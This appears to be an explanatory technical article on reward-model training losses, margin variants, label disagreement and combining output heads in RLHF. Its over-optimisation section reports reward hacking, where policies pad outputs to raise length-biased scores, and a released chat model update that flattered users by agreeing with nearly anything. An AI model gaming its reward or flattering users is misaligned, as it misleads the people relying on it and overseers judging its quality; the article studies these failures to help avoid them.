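# Margin ranking losses for reward models and reward over-optimisation

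## Reward models, preference pairs and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a single score for that output. Developers train it on human judgements. A labeller compares two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until the marked output tends to score higher. Developers then use the scores to improve a language model, called the policy. They may pick the best-scoring of several outputs, or use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

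Some tasks don't need a learned score because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running tests on code. Such a program returns 1 or 0, while a reward model typically returns any real number (*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can, because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned score. Reward models are still the usual choice for tasks that no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness, and *RRC* (2026) calls them the most widely adopted source of a learning signal. The main alternative is a language model that writes out a judgement, sometimes against a list of criteria. This approach can also use preference pairs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable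 LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the criteria and the model that judges by them on such pairs.

### From two outputs to one number

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for tips before a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves. If a labeller accepts the second summary and rejects the first, the dataset gains one row containing the post, the accepted summary and the rejected summary, but not how much better the accepted summary was.

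Such labels are noisy. In that project, the labellers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Collecting labels is also slow, so for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine outputs at once, which gives six to 36 pairs per ranking.

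A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, and its final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that final layer and had the network output a single number instead. In the usual design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear head computes this number by multiplying each entry of the last token's hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. The head uses the last token because, in a model that works from left to right, only that token's hidden state can depend on the entire prompt and output. Training changes the head's weights and normally those of the rest of the network as well.

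*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a linear function of the final embedding to produce the score, and the design has hardly changed since. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with a single pass through the network for each score. The network scores each output separately, and only the loss compares the two scores in a pair.

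### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard loss comes from a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and an item of strength p beats an item of strength q with probability p / (p + q). Now let the strengths be exponentials of scores, with a the score of the accepted output and r the score of the rejected one:

P(accepted wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^r)

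Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives

P(accepted wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − r)) = σ(a − r)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on a − r, the score gap. Training looks for the weights under which the recorded labels are most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of many probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, so the loss on one pair is

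loss = −log σ(a − r) = log(1 + e^−(a − r))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it the most common objective for reward models. With natural logarithms it takes these values:

| Score gap | Probability that the accepted output wins | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra gap |
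|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

The loss is higher for a wrong ranking than for a tie, and at a gap of −1 it is 1.313. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers it, but past a gap of 3 it has little further to fall. A margin loss changes how much further it can fall by setting a target size for the gap. Disagreement among labellers limits the gap. If 73% of them choose one output and 27% the other, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1 and rises as the gap widens further. With a single label per pair, that pair's own loss does not limit the gap in this way.

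The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. If the two summaries score 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313, and adding 100 to both scores changes neither. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A score of 2 on a cookery question and a score of 2 on a legal question therefore need not mean the same quality, and the pairs contain no information about whether they do. Developers usually choose a zero after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written reference summaries. Multiplying both original scores by three keeps the ranking the same but increases the gap from 1 to 3, which reduces the loss from 0.313 to 0.049.

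### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-n, the simplest use of the score, samples n outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the selected outputs have a different distribution from those of the original model, the reference policy. The KL divergence measures this difference in nats and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This grows slowly with n, from 0.19 nats for n = 2 to about 1.8 for n = 16, 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

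Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in these papers mostly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift:

reward = score − β × log(policy's probability of the output / reference policy's probability of it)

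If the policy now produces an output twenty times as often as the reference policy would, that output loses 0.3 points when β = 0.1, because the logarithm of 20 is about 3. The penalty is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's outputs equals β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the second reason.

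The size of the score gaps matters a good deal under this objective. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the policy that the objective would reach if training ran to completion. In that policy, each output's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 between the two summaries multiplies the odds of the better one by e^2, or about 7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by e^6, or about 400. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 would change nothing in best-of-n, because only the order of the scores counts. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on either procedure.

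### Over-optimisation

The learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which over-optimisation occurs only when true reward strictly decreases.

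Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its true quality plus 0.01 per token, because the longer answers in the training pairs happened to be more thorough. Two outputs in a typical pair differ by perhaps 20 tokens, so length changes the gap between their scores by 0.2 and seldom flips a ranking. The reward model therefore appears to perform well on held-out pairs. A policy optimised against this score starts with 100-token answers of quality 2.0, which score 3.0, and ends with padded 300-token answers of quality 1.5, which score 4.5. The proxy reward has risen by 1.5 while quality has fallen by 0.5.

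Real reward models have this bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes exploiting length and style as the most common form of reward hacking, which is any way of raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

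*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from longer outputs. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, PPO training raised the average output length from 100 tokens to 230. When outputs of similar length from before and after training were compared, only 2% of the gain in score remained. The figure was 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data. The researchers also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred its outputs to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. This is not strictly over-optimisation, because judged quality rose a little, although the judges may also prefer longer outputs. It does show that a reward score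 can rise almost entirely because outputs get longer.

Stiennon and colleagues also saw this fall with human labellers. They trained policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

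Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a similar failure in a publicly released model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. During training, a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other rewards. Offline benchmarks and tests with users had looked good, but some expert testers had found the model slightly off.

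### Overfitting is a different failure

A reward model can also overfit its training pairs, improving on those pairs while getting worse on pairs held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues saw this happen when they shuffled all their pairs into one dataset. Each output appeared in several pairs, and a single pass through the data was enough to overfit. They fixed the problem by putting all the pairs from each prompt into the same training step.

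The literature uses "overfitting" loosely. Stiennon and colleagues write in a caption that optimisation "eventually overfits", but their main text calls the same decline over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where both measurements concern the same task on different data, from over-optimisation, where the policy does get better at earning the score but the score is the wrong objective. Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the accepted output higher, will detect overfitting. It can easily miss over-optimisation, as it did for the reward model with the length bonus, because held-out pairs usually come from the same sources as the training pairs and the optimised policy's outputs do not.

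Overfitting can still cause over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs, where the first has a true score 1 higher than the other two. Labellers compare the first and second outputs a thousand times, but the first and third only once. That single comparison has a 0.27 probability of favouring the third output. If it does, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the third output's score rises without limit above the first's, and a policy optimised to maximise the scores ends up always producing the third output.

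This situation is normal for language models. The loss covers only labelled pairs, while the policy searches among outputs that no labeller has compared. Wang and colleagues say that strong optimisation pushes the policy into exactly the regions where the evaluator had little training data.

Training a reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of good and bad outputs may make it rely on more robust features of the text, and so rank unfamiliar outputs more accurately. It may instead only stretch the scores, including accidental bonuses for length, so that a KL penalty with the same β constrains the policy less. Reward models that add several output heads into one score could have the same problem, since the sum can stretch too. Best-of-n helps distinguish the two possibilities because it depends only on the ranking, so if a margin changes which outputs are selected, it has done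 more than stretch the scores.

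## What a margin does to the ranking loss

The Bradley-Terry loss sets no target for the score gap. A margin, m, sets how wide a gap is wide enough. Papers on reward models put it into the formula in four ways, and the resulting losses behave quite differently when labellers disagree or training runs for a long time.

### Four losses

Let g be the score gap, and let the "push" be the rate at which the loss falls as g grows. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to the push. A pair with zero push no longer affects training, and a negative push narrows the gap.

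| Loss | Formula | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, m − g) | 1 below the margin, 0 above it |
| Offset | −log σ(g − m) = log(1 + e^(m − g)) | σ(m − g) |
| Squared | (g − m)² | 2(m − g) |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(g) | m × σ(−g) |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the hinge and squared forms for reward models in *Skywork-Reward*, and report that neither ranked held-out pairs better than the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert presents the offset form as the margin loss for reward models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compare it with the scaled form in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They also point out that some methods use the same formulas to train the policy directly on preference pairs, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. For example, SLiC uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin, and IPO pulls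 the gap to a fixed value.

Suppose the accepted output is currently ahead by exactly 1. The losses and pushes are then:

| Loss at a gap of 1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | loss 0, push 0 | loss 0, push 0 | loss 2, push 1 |
| Offset | loss 0.313, push 0.269 | loss 0.693, push 0.5 | loss 2.127, push 0.881 |
| Squared | loss 1, push −2 | loss 0, push 0 | loss 4, push 4 |
| Scaled | loss 0, push 0 | loss 0.313, push 0.269 | loss 0.940, push 0.807 |

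The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once it reaches the margin. The squared loss also stops there, but it narrows any gap larger than the margin, so it penalises a reward model for overconfidence in an obvious preference.

The offset loss keeps pushing the gap wider even after it passes the margin, because its gradient never reaches zero. Its curve is the Bradley-Terry curve moved to the right by m, so the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.5 at the margin, the same as the plain loss has for a tie. For gaps far below the margin, the magnitude is close to 1, as in the hinge loss. The offset loss is a smoothed hinge loss and exceeds the hinge loss by at most 0.693, at the margin.

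In the scaled loss, m multiplies the plain loss rather than setting a target. A pair with m = 3 counts as three copies of the same pair, and a pair with m = 0 drops out of training. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as sampling stronger preferences more often. The scaled loss also keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart, however large the gap already is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this steady widening under the Bradley-Terry loss as useful for reinforcement learning, but also criticises the resulting scores as relative and uncalibrated.

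### Why use a margin at all

The hinge loss needs a margin m to work. With m = 0, the loss is zero whenever the accepted output scores at least as high as the rejected one, so a network can minimise it by giving every text a score of 0. Any positive m rules that solution out.

The size of a margin m shared by all pairs matters only when something limits the scores, such as a penalty on large weights or a short training run. Doubling the margin and all the scores doubles the hinge loss on every pair, so a network that is free to scale its scores can meet a margin of 2 by doubling the scores that met a margin of 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't need a margin to start training, because its gradient with respect to the score difference already has size 0.5 when the scores are equal.

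The support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, explicitly limits the scale of the scores. For preference pairs, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Training finds the shortest weight vector (the one with the smallest sum of squared weights) that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. This is equivalent to maximising the ratio of the smallest gap to the length of the weight vector. That ratio can be called the normalised gap, though it is known as the margin in the support vector literature. Scaling up all the scores can't increase it, because the gaps and the length of the weight vector grow by the same factor. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) trace the pairwise hinge loss to RankSVM, a version of the support vector machine for ranking that Joachims published in 2002.

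A large normalised gap is attractive because there are theorems that connect it with accuracy on new data. Chittepu and colleagues prove one for the offset loss, in which every pair i may have its own margin m_i. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training pairs,

share of new pairs misranked ≤ 1.44 × average offset loss + (2LR/n) × √(sum of 1/m_i²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

Here L caps the length of the weight vector, and R caps the length of the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors. The proof uses a third curve, the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair, 0 for a gap of at least m, and a straight line in between. The average ramp loss is at least the share of misranked pairs and at most 1.44 times the average offset loss. The ramp's slope is 1/m, so a larger margin makes the ramp loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the network is less able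 to fit the training pairs by chance. The middle term in the bound measures that ability.

A larger margin shrinks the middle term but raises the first. Take 10,000 pairs, L = 10, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose training has produced a gap of 6 on every pair. With a margin of 1, the bound on the error is 0.24. With a margin of 3 it falls to 0.16, but with a margin of 5 it rises to 0.52, because the gap then exceeds the margin by only 1. Weak pairs greatly increase the middle term, since one pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as a hundred pairs with a margin of 1. Chittepu and colleagues use this to explain why one of their ways of choosing training pairs, which includes fewer weak ones, did better on unfamiliar data.

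The theorem is weaker support for margin losses than it appears. It holds for every weight vector within the cap, whichever loss produced it, so a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss gets the same guarantee if it happens to have wide gaps. Tripling the margins does not change the middle term if the weight vector also becomes three times as long. Chittepu and colleagues say that the theorem assumes a linear score and gives intuition, not a guarantee, for large networks. It also assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, which is not true of an optimised policy's outputs or of the unfamiliar data that the theorem was supposed to explain.

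The remaining reason for a margin is that some preferences are stronger than others. Liu, Qin and colleagues compare two lists of three outputs, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats both lists identically, although the second is close to a three-way tie. Their own remedy is a scaled loss that weights each pair partly by the difference in "gain", where an output with label y has a gain of 2^y − 1. For the same predicted order, the pair of best and worst outputs in the first list gets about fifty times the weight of the corresponding pair in the second.

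An offset loss instead puts the strength of the preference into the target. In Lambert's example, annotators rate the accepted output 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. But the sigmoid has its own scale, on which each point of gap multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. A margin of 3 therefore treats a three-point rating difference as odds of about 20 to 1, and the five-point scale gives no reason to use that conversion. Developers can multiply the rating difference by a constant to change the conversion, but they have to find a suitable value for it.

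### When labellers disagree

If 75% of labellers prefer output A to output B and 25% prefer B, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by the log-odds, log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Now add a margin of 1. In the usual setup the margin goes to whichever output won that particular label. If g is A's score minus B's, then the labels for A ask for a g of at least 1, while the labels for B ask for a g of at most −1. With p as the share that prefers A, the average loss is

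p × log(1 + e^(m − g)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^(m + g))

At the minimum, the pushes from the two groups of labels balance:

p × σ(m − g) = (1 − p) × σ(m + g)

Write k for the odds p/(1 − p), M for e^m and x for e^g. The sigmoids become M/(x + M) and Mx/(1 + Mx), and the equation turns into k(1 + Mx) = x(x + M), or

x² − M(k − 1)x − k = 0

The positive solution is

e^g = [M(k − 1) + √(M²(k − 1)² + 4k)] / 2

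With no margin, M is 1 and the formula reduces to e^g = k. With k = 3 and m = 1, it gives e^g = 5.94, so the best gap is 1.78. The ordinary sigmoid converts that gap to 86% of labellers preferring A, although k = 3 means that 75% do.

At k = 1 the best gap is zero for every m, so a margin doesn't create a preference when the labels are evenly split. When noisy labels favour one response, the margin increases the gap by a much larger factor for small majorities than for large ones. For odds close to even, the formula multiplies the gap by about (M + 1)/2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3. With m = 3, a split of 51 to 49 therefore gives a gap of 0.41 instead of 0.04. Without a margin, a gap of 0.41 would correspond to a split of 60 to 40. For a large majority, the margin adds roughly m to the gap, which is a much smaller proportional increase.

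With a margin, σ(g − m) no longer gives probabilities for a contest with two outcomes, because the probabilities of a win for A and a win for B add up to less than 1. With equal scores and m = 1, each is 0.27, which leaves 0.46 for neither. This would be a sensible model of labellers who can declare a tie. If the dataset contains only wins, training has to widen the score gaps to make ties less probable.

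A margin can also make the best gaps for different pairs inconsistent with one another. Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer B to a third output, C. If the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they prefer A to C are 3 × 3 = 9, or a probability of 90%. The plain loss is lowest at gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, which three scores can produce because 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. With m = 1, the best gap for A over C on its own is 3.10, but the best gaps for the other two pairs add up to 3.56, so no three scores can produce all three gaps. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, training converges to gaps of about 1.67, 1.67 and 3.34, none of which is the best gap for its pair.

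A margin can change a ranking. Suppose labellers compare a fourth output D only with C, and prefer D with odds of 10 to 1, while they compare A only with B, and B with C. D is then slightly better than A, since A's odds against C are 9 to 1. The plain loss puts D 2.30 above C and A 2.20 above C, which is the right order. With a margin of 1, D is 3.21 above C but A is 3.56 above C, because A's lead is the sum of two gaps and the margin widens each one. Best-of-n would now choose A over D, even though A is slightly worse.

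The other losses respond to the same votes as follows, with m = 1 throughout and the same margin or weight on every label:

| Loss | Best gap at 75% | Best gap at 90% | Two 75% gaps added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Scaled | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Offset | 1.78 | 3.10 | 3.56 |
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A hinge loss with a common margin discards the information about preference strength that the plain loss gets from the vote shares. Below the margin, each label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 1 and each label for B pushes it down with the same force, so the majority moves the gap to m. Past m, the labels for A exert no force and the minority pushes the gap back. The best gap is therefore exactly m whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The squared loss keeps some of the information about strength, since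 its best gap is m(2p − 1), but that gap can never exceed m, and the best gaps don't add across pairs.

The scaled loss doesn't change the best gap, because multiplying all the labels on a pair by the same number doesn't change the odds. The odds do change if labels on the same pair have different weights. If the labellers who prefer A do so strongly, and each of their labels gets a weight of 3 and so counts as three votes, while the dissenters' labels get a weight of 1, the effective odds are 9 instead of 3, and the best gap is 2.20.

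The offset loss also has a consistent version, in which each pair has a fixed margin whose sign stays the same whichever output a label prefers. If A's average rating is one point above B's, the loss uses g − 1 for a label preferring A and 1 − g for a label preferring B. The best gap is then log k + m, or 2.10 in the example. Rating differences add up along a chain just as log-odds do, so the scores stay consistent. The ordinary recipe, which uses a positive margin for whichever output won the label, lacks this consistency.

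Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, but the calculation still applies to groups of pairs that the network can't distinguish. If the network trains on a thousand comparisons between a terse answer and a thorough one, and the thorough answer wins 750, the pushes on its scores for the two styles balance in the same way as those on the scores for A and B.

### When every pair can be ranked correctly

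A large network can often fit every label in its training data, including the wrong ones. The simplest case to analyse is a linear score on linearly separable data, where some choice of weights ranks every training pair as labelled. No finite score gap then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, because scaling up those weights widens every gap and lowers the loss further.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. After t steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss in this setting, they are

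w(t) = w* × log t + a remainder

where w* is the support vector machine's solution, the shortest weight vector with a gap of at least 1 on every pair. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the logarithm eventually swamps it. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles, and it settles on the direction with the largest normalised gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses this separation of scale from direction: late in training the weights mostly get longer and rotate only slowly.

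This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all the gaps are wide, the gradient with respect to a pair's gap g has size close to e^(−g). As the scores spread out, the pairs with the smallest gaps come to dominate the sum, and each step improves those pairs more than the rest. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that a wide family of losses with fast-falling tails leads to the same direction, whereas losses with heavier tails do not.

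This result weakens the argument from generalisation bounds for adding a margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain that plain logistic regression generalises well because it already finds the direction the bounds favour. In this setting, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the benefit of a large normalised gap without an added margin, provided training runs long enough.

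Adding one anyway makes no difference to the destination. For wide gaps the offset loss is approximately

log(1 + e^(m − g)) ≈ e^m × e^(−g)

so the margin multiplies the pair's push by the constant e^m, which is 2.7 for m = 1 and 20 for m = 3. If every pair has the same margin, all the pushes grow by the same factor and their balance is unchanged. If the margins differ, the balance changes at first, but no fixed factor can keep up with exponentials as the scores stretch.

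Suppose one pair has no margin and a gap of 1, and another has a margin of 3 and a gap of 2. Their pushes are 0.27 and 0.73, so the pair with the margin has almost three times as much influence. When training has tripled the scores, the gaps are 3 and 6, and both pushes are 0.05. At ten times the original scores, the gaps are 10 and 20, and the pair with the margin has about a thousandth of the other's influence. By then, the pairs with the smallest gaps have the most influence, as they would without margins.

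Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, which studies classifiers for data in which one class is rare. Their loss can multiply an example's loss by a weight, add an offset inside the exponential, and multiply the score. They took the weight vector that minimises this loss under a limit on the vector's length, then let the limit grow. On separable data, the loss weights and offsets had no effect on the vector's final direction, but multiplying the score changed it. Their theorem uses one setting per class, but the argument carries over to a setting for every pair, because the gaps between scores eventually become large compared with any fixed set of margins. Adding an offset or weighting the loss therefore leads to the same final ranking as the plain loss.

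They also tested this on 100 synthetic examples, about a tenth of them from the rare class. They trained linear classifiers well past zero training error and averaged the results over 25 runs. The classifiers with additive offsets performed like an ordinary support vector machine. Those with multiplied scores performed like a support vector machine designed to give the rare class a larger margin, and had a lower error when both classes counted equally. The corresponding change for a reward model would be to divide each pair's gap by its margin inside the sigmoid. Training would then tend towards the shortest weight vector for which every gap is at least as large as its margin, so the differences in margin would still affect the final weights.

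The margins also affect the solution under the squared loss, which has a finite target for every pair. A linear model with enough features can match all the targets exactly. Soudry and colleagues recall the standard result that gradient descent from zero then finds the shortest weight vector that fits, which depends on the targets. Under the hinge loss, gradient descent stops at the first set of weights that meets all the margins. Many sets do, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the path unless a penalty on the weights determines which one is chosen.

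### Why short training may differ

Reward models are far from this limit. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting. Chittepu and colleagues, who trained policies directly on preference pairs, found that a second pass lowered held-out accuracy by two to three points with each of their baseline losses.

Training also approaches the limiting direction extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. The *Skywork-Reward* models trained for about 1,280 steps (two passes over about 82,000 pairs in batches of 128). If the linear theory applied to them, halving the remaining distance would take about 1.6 million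 steps in total.

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the slowness with an image classifier. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Its loss on those held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the remaining mistakes more confident. A reward model could likewise rank better while its held-out loss gets worse, so held-out loss is a poor way to compare models whose scores have different scales.

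Two further assumptions of the theorem fail in practice. It assumes a linear score, or a network whose features have stopped changing, whereas reward-model training normally changes the whole network. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas both *Skywork-Reward* and Chittepu and colleagues used a variant of the optimiser Adam. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not reach the same direction on a simple dataset. Adam also rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels any factor that multiplies all the pushes alike, so scaling the loss by the same m for every pair should change almost nothing.

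Early in training, a constant margin also changes how much different pairs count. Under the plain loss, a misranked pair with a gap of −1 gets a push of 0.73, about 15 times the 0.05 for a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3. With a margin of 3, the pushes are 0.98 and 0.5, a ratio of about 2. In a short training run, the margin therefore shifts emphasis from mistakes to pairs the model already ranks correctly. This could protect the model from learning wrong labels if they account for many of the apparent mistakes, but it also gives the model less chance to learn from hard, correctly labelled pairs before training ends.

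## How several output heads are summed into one score

A ranking loss uses one score gap per preference pair, so a reward model with several output heads has to combine their outputs into one score. Developers can add the outputs before computing the loss and train only the total on preference pairs, but then no head measures anything individually. They can also train each head on its own labels, such as ratings for helpfulness or verbosity, and add the outputs afterwards.

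### Heads trained only through their total

Let h be the hidden state of the last token, and let head k multiply it by a weight vector w_k. With K heads, the total score is

w_1·h + w_2·h + … + w_K·h = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K)·h

The sum of K linear heads is a single linear head whose weights are the sums of the original weights. One head can therefore produce every ranking that K heads can, whatever the margin.

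Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and two heads have weights (2, −1) and (−1, 3), which sum to (1, 2). If the accepted output's hidden state exceeds the rejected one's by (1, 0.5), the heads give gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2. Adding 10 to the first head's first weight and subtracting 10 from the second head's first weight changes the gaps to 11.5 and −9.5, but the total is still 2, and so every loss computed from it is the same. Both versions fit the preference pairs equally well, so calling either head "helpfulness" would be arbitrary.

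Training doesn't give the heads separate roles either. On each pair, gradient descent changes every head's weights by the learning rate times the rate at which the loss falls as the score margin grows, times the difference between the two hidden states. This update is the same for every head, so the heads differ only by their random starting values. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes those differences and leaves K copies of one head. Adam also updates every head identically, because the heads have identical gradient histories.

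Extra heads change the speed of training and the scale of the scores. With K heads, the total score moves K times as far per step as a single head's score would. A penalty on squared weights also becomes weaker. The penalty for a combined weight vector W is smallest when each head has weights W/K, which gives K × |W/K|² = |W|²/K. With five heads, this is a fifth of the penalty on a single head with weights W. This matters for margins because the size of a shared margin has an effect only when something limits the scores. If a model with five such heads beats a model with one, the single-head model might have matched it with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty.

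Summing heads that have their own hidden layers is equivalent to using one head with a wider hidden layer, but not to using one linear head. The preference pairs don't determine what each head's output represents.

Suppose the margin is 1 and two heads give gaps of +4 and −1. The total gap is 3, so the hinge loss is zero and training on this pair changes neither head, even though the second head ranks the pair wrongly. The offset loss is 0.127, and its push of 0.119 acts equally on both heads. If each head had its own hinge loss, the second head would have a loss of 2 and a push of 1.

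This mistake is harmless when only the total matters. It becomes a problem if a developer treats the incorrect head's output as a safety score or later changes the weights. With weights of 1 and 5, the gap becomes 4 − 5 = −1, so the rejected output scores higher.

### Heads with labels of their own

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward models trained on these ratings have a linear layer with five outputs, and the loss is the squared difference between each output and its rating. Because each output has its own error, an accurate helpfulness prediction can't cancel out an inaccurate verbosity prediction.

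Ratings also give the scores a fixed zero. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that predicted ratings are therefore comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. These constants cancel when a developer adds the heads' scores and compares two outputs for the same prompt, but not if the developer applies a threshold or a nonlinear function to each score before adding.

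A fixed weighted sum of linear attribute heads is equivalent to a single linear head when the model is used. Williams (2024) makes the more general point in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* that a weighted sum of rewards is formally just a single reward, though it may be easier to specify. The attribute labels change how training arrives at that single head, and they let developers inspect the parts and reweight them without retraining.

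### The head with the larger spread

Suppose a helpfulness head's scores for the outputs to a prompt have a standard deviation of 5, and a safety head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two sets of scores are independent and normally distributed, their unweighted sum ranks 97% of pairs of outputs the same way as the helpfulness head. It ranks only 53% the same way as the safety head, when chance alone would give 50%. When the two heads rank a pair differently, the sum matches the helpfulness head 94% of the time.

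Suppose output A scores 12 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while output B scores 10 and 1.7. The totals are 12.2 and 11.7, so A wins, although B is safer by three standard deviations and less helpful by under half of one. Dividing each score by its head's standard deviation (5 for helpfulness, 0.5 for safety) gives A 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8 and B 2.0 + 3.4 = 5.4, so B wins. After this rescaling, the sum agrees with each head on 75% of pairs.

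The imbalance is even larger under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If training runs to completion, the policy's average score on each head rises by that head's variance divided by β. The averages here rise by 25/β and 0.25/β, so a tenfold difference in standard deviation becomes a hundredfold difference in gain.

A margin can unintentionally give one head more weight in the sum than another. On pairs where 75% of labellers agree, a head trained with an offset margin of 1 counts about 1.6 times as much as a head trained without one.

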